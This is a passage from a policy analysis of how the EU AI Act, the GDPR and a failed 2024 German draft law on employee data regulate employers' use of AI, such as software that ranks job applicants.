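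Germany and the DGB got their opening clause. Article 2(11) lets the EU and member states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allow more favourable collective agreements. The clause entered the negotiations through the Parliament's June 2023 position, which the DGB supported. The German government also stressed its support for such a clause during the talks, according to DLA Piper's *German government provides information on its plans for AI and employee protection*. It is impossible to tell from the public documents how much this support contributed.

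The clause protects the three AI provisions of 2021 and the older right over monitoring technology. It would also cover new rules, such as the compulsory right of co-determination over AI that the DGB wants, but the EU does not require Germany to pass any. The DGB reads the clause as an invitation to legislate and has called on the government to create a legal framework for AI and "good work". The employers' confederation, the BDA, drew the opposite conclusion and warned in December 2024 against a German "special path" in employment law when implementing the AI Act, Table.Briefings' *AI Act* (2024) reported.

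Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk AI system. The DGB welcomed this duty but did not expect it to give works councils much information that they could not already demand under German law. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act leaves existing duties to inform and consult workers in place. The new duty matters more in establishments without a works council, which are the great majority. Employees there have only general individual rights to be told about technical changes to their jobs, whereas Article 26(7) applies specifically to AI.

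The EU went further on emotion recognition than the Council had wanted. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the BDA's guide, the ban covers emotions and intentions such as anger, shame or satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. A haulage company may therefore still use a camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep.

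### The applicant-ranking software under the AI Act

The software from the 2021 Act's example, which ranks job applicants for a company with 600 employees, is clearly high-risk because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The vendor can't claim the exemption from high-risk classification, because scoring people on their suitability for a job is profiling. Under the Council's 2022 text, the vendor could have argued that the ranking was accessory because a recruiter makes the decision. A tool that only removes duplicate applications would normally be exempt.

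The company would need someone who understands the ranking and has the authority to overrule it. It would have to inform the works council and any employees affected, such as those who apply for an internal post. Article 26 would also require it to tell outside applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help assess them. A rejected applicant could complain to the supervisory authority. If the rejection had serious enough effects, the applicant could also demand an explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. German works council law does little for outside applicants, so they probably gain more from the AI Act than the company's employees do.

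The AI Act gives the works council information but no veto. Its right to approve selection guidelines still comes from § 95 of the Works Constitution Act. But the vendor's instructions and the logs could give the council's expert something concrete to examine, making the German right to an expert more useful.

If the vendor then added a video interview and scored how enthusiastic candidates look, the feature would fall under the ban, because the Commission interprets "workplace" to include recruitment in its guidelines of February 2025. The company could not make the feature lawful through documentation and supervision.

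### The delay to December 2027 and the German supervisor

Nearly all of these duties have yet to take effect. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for some systems, according to a Bundestag paper on the proposal to delay them. In summer 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for employment software to 2 December 2027. In the recitals of the amendment, *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that technical standards for providers had come late, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

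The new date, December 2027, is 40 months after the Act took effect. In 2023 the BDI and BDA had asked for 36 months. Until the new date, employers do not have to follow the AI Act's special duties for ranking software, but the ban on emotion recognition, the GDPR and the rights of works councils already apply. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the rules apply, as the German government had wanted, unless their design changes significantly. A company that installs ranking software before then may avoid the duties for years, although the software may lose the exemption if its vendor keeps updating it.

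The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which covers employees' knowledge of AI. Employers must now take measures to promote this knowledge, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The BDA tells its members that they don't need certificates to prove their staff's skills and that the Act sets no fine for breaching this article. It adds that a company that does nothing could be liable if damage results.

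Germany needs a national law to name its supervisory authorities and set rules for fines. The draft, known as KI-MIG, gives most of the supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy and telecommunications networks. In its comments, the state of Hessen supported this on the condition that the agency hires enough qualified staff. It argued that a single authority would interpret the Act more consistently. On staffing, it pointed to § 14 of the draft, under which some applications to test high-risk systems in real conditions would count as approved if the agency did not respond in time. Staffing is a particular concern for employment software, since the agency has little experience with hiring or dismissal.

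In a guide dated 10 August 2026, the BDA still wrote that companies faced no fines yet because German lawmakers first had to designate the authorities. Parts of the guide seem older, since it describes the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI as forthcoming, although they appeared in early 2025. The BDA warns that employers who break the Act may still have to pay damages.

### Fewer rules or more?

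The employers wanted the Omnibus to do more than delay the rules. In February 2026 the BDA's *AI at work* called provisions on the workplace "conceptually alien" to the AI Act and asked EU lawmakers to delete the protection in Article 26(7). It argued that a 2002 EU directive already governs how employers inform and consult employees, and that Article 2(11), which the unions had fought for, leaves national labour law intact.

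The employers' argument is fairly strong for a large company with a works council but weaker elsewhere. The 2002 directive applies only to companies or establishments above a minimum size, and it works mainly through employee representatives, whom most German establishments do not have. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform affected workers as well as their representatives. The BDA did not succeed, and its own August guide still lists the duty.

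Roxana Mînzatu, a vice-president of the European Commission, plans to present legislation on quality jobs by the end of 2026, and the European Trade Union Confederation wants it to cover AI in the workplace. The EU's employment ministers discussed the idea on 9 March 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Quality jobs*, Austria welcomed a new European framework, while Belgium, Sweden and Estonia opposed new rules without a solid justification. State secretary Michael Schäfer, who spoke for Germany, pointed out that the AI Act already contains provisions on employment. He also mentioned a new initiative with Italy for a network to study how AI affects the labour market.

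Schäfer's remark suggests that he preferred the existing rules, but he is not reported to have rejected new ones. Bas called for AI regulation the same year, so the government may not have had a settled position.

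## The attempt to pass an employee data law

An employer who ranks job applicants or times warehouse workers processes personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. Data protection law therefore covers many systems that the AI Act does not. Its general rules come from the EU's GDPR, which contains very little on employment. German politicians have discussed a separate law on employee data for decades. In 2010 the cabinet sent a bill to the Bundestag, which never passed it. The 2024 draft never reached the Bundestag.

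### The ruling on Hessen's law

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states set "more specific rules" for employee data, by law or through collective agreements. Germany did so in § 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act. Its central sentence, in § 26(1), allows employers to process data they need to hire someone, carry out the employment relationship or end it. The courts have had to decide case by case what an employer needs.

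During the pandemic, schools in Hessen streamed lessons by video. The education ministry wanted consent from pupils or their parents, but not from teachers. It relied instead on § 23 of Hessen's data protection law, which allowed public employers to process whatever data the employment relationship required. The teachers' staff council went to court, and the judges in Wiesbaden asked the European Court of Justice whether a rule like this meets Article 88.

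The Court of Justice ruled on 30 March 2023 (C-34/21) that national rules on employee data must be more specific than the GDPR and can't simply repeat its conditions for lawful processing. Under Article 88(2), they must also include suitable measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. National courts must disregard a rule that doesn't meet these requirements, unless it qualifies as a legal basis under Article 6(3), which concerns legal duties and public tasks.

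Hessen's rule did little more than permit necessary processing, and § 26(1) has almost the same wording. The Court did not rule on § 26, but that wording seems unlikely to pass the same test. According to Cardillo (2025), in *Entwurf eines neuen Beschäftigtendatengesetz*, the Federal Labour Court found in May 2023 that § 26 does not apply without restriction. The parts of § 26 on consent and sensitive data are more detailed and more likely to remain valid.

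Employers can still process employee data, because Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary for a contract, a legal duty or a legitimate interest. The main harm is legal uncertainty. § 26 has not been repealed, but its main sentence is probably unusable, and no German statute explains what "necessary" means for HR software.

### Hiring scores and works agreements

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary to conclude a contract, if a law permits it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

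Whether Article 22 covers a hiring decision depends almost entirely on the word "solely". A ranking that recruiters almost always follow may also fall under the article, by the logic of the Schufa ruling on credit scores (C-634/21). But Schufa was an outside agency, and the Court wanted to close a gap between the agency that calculated the score and the bank that used it. That gap doesn't exist when a company runs its own ranking software, so a court could decide a hiring case differently.

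In February 2025 the Court added a right to a proper explanation (C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that such a customer can demand to know, in understandable terms, how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. This right also depends on Article 22, so a rejected applicant first has to show that the software effectively made the decision.

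A works council cannot make an unlawful use of ranking software lawful by signing an agreement on it. In a case about the HR software Workday, a German employer had sent employee data to its parent company, including data that its works agreement did not cover. The European Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that works agreements must comply with the GDPR's general principles and that judges may review them fully (C-65/23). The Federal Labour Court later awarded the employee 200 euros in damages.

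### From the advisory council to the ministries' proposals

In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to examine whether Germany needed a separate law on employee data. In June 2020 the Denkfabrik convened an independent advisory council to examine the question, chaired by Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former justice minister. Its members came from law, computer science, ethics, psychology, company practice and the data protection authorities. The council heard from the DGB, the BDA and Matthias Spielkamp, a co-founder of AlgorithmWatch.

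In January 2022 the council delivered its report, the *Bericht des unabhängigen, interdisziplinären Beirats zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz*, which "emphatically" recommended a law on AI at work. The report defined AI broadly, including algorithmic systems so complex that only experts, if anyone, can follow them. This definition would cover a good deal of software that doesn't use machine learning.

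The members split on most of the points that divide employers and unions. A majority would allow covert monitoring, if at all, only as a last resort to uncover crimes. One minority would extend it to serious breaches of duty, and another would ban it altogether. A majority thought works agreements would improve data protection only if works councils got better support in the Works Constitution Act. A minority wanted more such agreements anyway, with incentives for employers.

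The DGB published its own complete bill in February 2022. A year later, the labour ministry's Denkfabrik and the interior ministry completed a joint paper, *Vorschläge für einen modernen Beschäftigtendatenschutz*, which built on the council's recommendations and covered twelve areas of regulation. In spring 2023 the Denkfabrik discussed the paper with unions, employers, works councils, researchers and supervisory authorities.

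The paper contained no draft clauses, but some of its promises were fairly concrete. The ministries wanted to increase transparency about AI, prevent continuous records of employees' movements or performance, and allow covert monitoring only where an employer had no other way to investigate a specific suspicion of a crime. They also wanted to protect self-employed people who work through online platforms. They were vaguer about works councils, mainly promising to evaluate the 2021 Act.

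The Denkfabrik also ran a group with the union IG Metall on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. In March 2023 the group published a working paper, *Daten und Gute Arbeit*. In the Deutscher Bundestag paper of 2025, the government explained that the group was set up because this kind of management was spreading across industries. It did not attribute any clause of the later draft to the group.

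### What the 2024 draft would have required

The ministries' draft, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung eines fairen Umgangs mit Beschäftigtendaten* by BMAS and BMI (2024), has thirty sections and would have replaced § 26 entirely. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI (§ 2(5)), but its strictest rules apply to profiling, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as performance or reliability. These rules apply whether or not the profiling uses AI, so a vendor could not avoid them by arguing that its product is ordinary statistics.

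Under § 24, an employer may profile employees only for a specific purpose, and only if its interests "substantially" outweigh theirs. For ordinary processing, the employer's interests only have to outweigh those of the employees (§ 3). The employer must consider, among other things, whether the statistical method is suitable, how likely it is to discriminate and whether people can understand the results. § 24(4) bans profiling that analyses or predicts emotions, and profiling that uses communications data to assess employees' relationships with each other.

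The German draft's ban on emotion recognition is wider than the AI Act's. The European Commission reads the EU ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Software that looks for frustration in employees' emails would be legal under that reading, but not under the German draft.

**What employers must disclose.** Under the draft, an employer who processes employee data with AI must inform the people affected by the time the processing starts (§ 10). On request, the employer must also explain how the system works and what it has done to check for errors and discrimination. If the employer uses profiling, it must name the main criteria and their relative weight even if no one asks (§ 25). Employees can then ask for their own results (§ 26).

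The draft law requires a person to actively approve or reject any proposed decision that would seriously affect an employee (§ 24(7)). Afterwards, the employee can demand an explanation, comment on the result and have the decision reviewed (§ 27). The employer must give a reasoned answer within four weeks or, if the employee prefers, discuss the matter in person.

Under the draft, employers could normally monitor people only briefly, and either for a specific reason or in spot checks (§ 18). Longer monitoring would require especially important interests, such as protecting lives or IT security, and could not be used to check performance (§ 19). Employers also could not check performance with monitoring data they had collected for another purpose (§ 23). The ministries had moved towards the employers' position on covert monitoring since 2023, and § 20 would allow it for serious breaches of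 duty as well as crimes.

§ 11 of the draft would generally have barred courts from using unlawfully processed data when an employee challenged a dismissal or another measure based on them, with an exception for an obvious imbalance between the employee's privacy and the employer's interest. This would have changed court practice. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court let an employer use footage from an openly installed camera to prove misconduct, even if the recording did not fully comply with data protection law. The advisory council had been divided on the point, and the ministries had only promised to examine it.

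Works councils get only one new right of co-determination, over the appointment and dismissal of the company's data protection officer (§ 12). If an employee asks, the employer must also send the works council the explanation of a decision based on profiling, and the council may join the discussion with the employee's consent (§ 27(3)). Under § 7, works agreements cannot decide whether processing is lawful. The provisions do not give works councils the "procedural" right over AI that the DGB had demanded since 2021.

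### The applicant-ranking software under the draft

At the company with 600 employees, the draft would have mattered mainly to job applicants. The draft counts them as employees (§ 2) and extends the profiling rules to them (§ 13(2)).

The company would first have to show that its interest in ranking substantially outweighs the applicants' interest in not having software score them. It would have a decent argument with 400 applications for one post, but probably not with twelve. It would also have to fix in advance which characteristics the software evaluates. Under § 14(4), it could not use profiling to infer anything it may not ask about, such as a disability or union membership.

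The company would then have had to tell every applicant the main criteria and their weights. This is easy if HR managers set the weights. If the software derives the criteria from past hires, the company may have to get both the criteria and the weights from the vendor. § 25 would have pushed companies towards simpler software or vendors willing to explain their products.

A recruiter would have to approve each rejection. This could amount to no more than a click, although the company would also have to make careful checking easier. Rejected applicants would gain more from the right to an explanation and a review, because it would apply even if profiling only prepared the decision, so they would not first have to prove that the software made it. They could apparently even ask the company to send the explanation to its works council, which otherwise has little to do with outside applicants.

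The draft would have required a company to delete a rejected applicant's data within three months unless a lawsuit was pending or likely, or the applicant agreed to stay on file (§ 17). This would have protected privacy, but it might have made discrimination harder to detect, because the people the software ranked low would be missing from the data an auditor would use. The company could have kept anonymised records, but making them anonymous can mean removing details the auditor needs.

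Job applicants can currently rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation that goes with it, and anti-discrimination law. The AI Act's duties to inform applicants and explain decisions to them do not apply until December 2027. The draft law would have taken effect the day after publication, so if parliament had passed it in 2025, applicants would have had comparable rights at least two years earlier.

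### The employers' objections

Bitkom (2025) called the draft too rigid and bureaucratic in many areas, including monitoring and the use of AI. In *Einführung eines Beschäftigtendatengesetzes* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's public lobbying register (Lobbyregister), the association welcomed the added legal clarity but complained that many requirements went beyond the GDPR and imposed extra duties to document and disclose.

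The ministries had estimated that the law would cost businesses about 4 million euros a year, plus a one-time 3.5 million. Germany has more than three million companies, so the annual cost averages little more than a euro each. The estimate is hard to take at face value because it covers only the duties to provide information. It leaves out what companies would spend on replacing software and on legal advice about whether one interest "substantially" outweighs another. Bitkom's complaint about bureaucracy is therefore stronger than the official estimate suggests.

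Its complaint about going beyond the GDPR is weaker, because after the ruling on Hessen a national law that merely repeats the GDPR serves no purpose. Germany can pass specific rules or none, and the main question is how strict any rules should be.

Companies that operate across borders have a further reason to prefer no employee data law. Bitkom (2023) argued that uniform European HR processes matter to all companies, including small ones, and that many groups let one subsidiary handle HR work for the others. The ministries partly addressed this concern in § 30, which expressly allows companies in a group to share employee data for centralised administration if the employer's or the group company's interests prevail. But a group with staff in ten countries would still have needed a separate German procedure for profiling.

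The Bavarian employers' association vbw called an employee data law superfluous, arguing that the GDPR and the Federal Data Protection Act already protect employees enough (Lobbyregister's *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes* (2024)). Its argument about the Federal Data Protection Act is weaker since the Court cast doubt on § 26. The software company SAP had a narrower concern, that giving works councils a say in appointing data protection officers could compromise the officers' independence (Lobbyregister's *Beschäftigtendatengesetz* (2024)). But at present employers alone choose these officers, even though the officers are supposed to check them.

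### The case for a law

The unions' main argument is that employees who suspect software has treated them unfairly have to prove it with records their employer holds. AlgorithmWatch has also argued, in its work on HR software, that employees and works councils can challenge an evaluation only if they understand how the system arrived at it.

Court cases from the Netherlands support this. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used their GDPR rights to demand data about how the platforms assigned rides, set prices and rated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal largely sided with them. *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026) reports that four Uber drivers also contested the deactivation of their accounts over suspected fraud, and that in three of these cases the court found Uber had not proved any meaningful human involvement.

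Employers can point out that these drivers won under the existing GDPR, without any German law, but the drivers had to litigate for years. § 27 would have given a German employee an explanation within weeks, without a dispute over whether the decision was fully automated.

### Why the draft failed

The ministries had planned to present a bill by autumn 2023, halfway through the parliamentary term, but their draft is dated 8 October 2024. On 6 November Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner of the FDP, and the coalition broke up. The Social Democrats and Greens remained in government without a majority, and Germany elected a new Bundestag in February 2025.

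The cabinet had not adopted the draft, so no bill reached the Bundestag. A later government is free to take up the text again. It is unclear whether the FDP would have accepted the draft if the coalition had survived.

In a passage on AI, the 2025 coalition agreement calls for fair handling of data in companies, but it does not announce an employee data act. In August 2025 the government listed the draft among the Denkfabrik's work from the previous term and did not mention a successor (Deutscher Bundestag). The labour ministry's account of its projects, *Vorhaben in der 21. Wahlperiode* (BMAS), includes pensions, the minimum wage, basic income support and collective pay standards in public contracts.

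Companies are still interested in the subject. The vbw's entry opposing a separate law was still current in the lobby register in May 2026, although that may only mean that nobody had removed it. In August, *KI-Nutzung am Arbeitsplatz und was Sie arbeitsrechtlich beachten müssen*, on the business website business-wissen.de, said that Germany had no special labour law rules on the use of AI. This is about right, except that it overlooks the three provisions of 2021.

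In November 2026 Schweitzer presented a reform of labour law meant to give companies more flexibility (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren*, 2026). A week later the cabinet agreed to make fixed-term contracts easier (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Regierung erleichtert Befristungen von Jobs*, 2026). Wenckebach's *Reformpaket* (2026) criticised the package for weakening protection against dismissal and mainly benefiting companies. The government does not appear to have presented a new employee data bill by December 2026.

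Meanwhile, the EU may narrow the GDPR rights that German employees still depend on. The European Parliament is debating a Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR. This is separate from the omnibus that delayed the AI Act. Under the Commission's proposal, an employer could refuse an employee's request for their personal data if its purpose is something other than data protection, such as getting evidence for a labour dispute.

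For the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to four past cases that had led to successful lawsuits or action by the authorities, including cases involving Uber and Ola. They concluded that employees would find it harder to get similar results (Turki). The advisory council had accepted a similar limit in 2022, when it called access to data essential for transparency as long as employees do not demand it for extraneous reasons. It did not settle whether preparing a lawsuit against one's employer counts as an extraneous reason.
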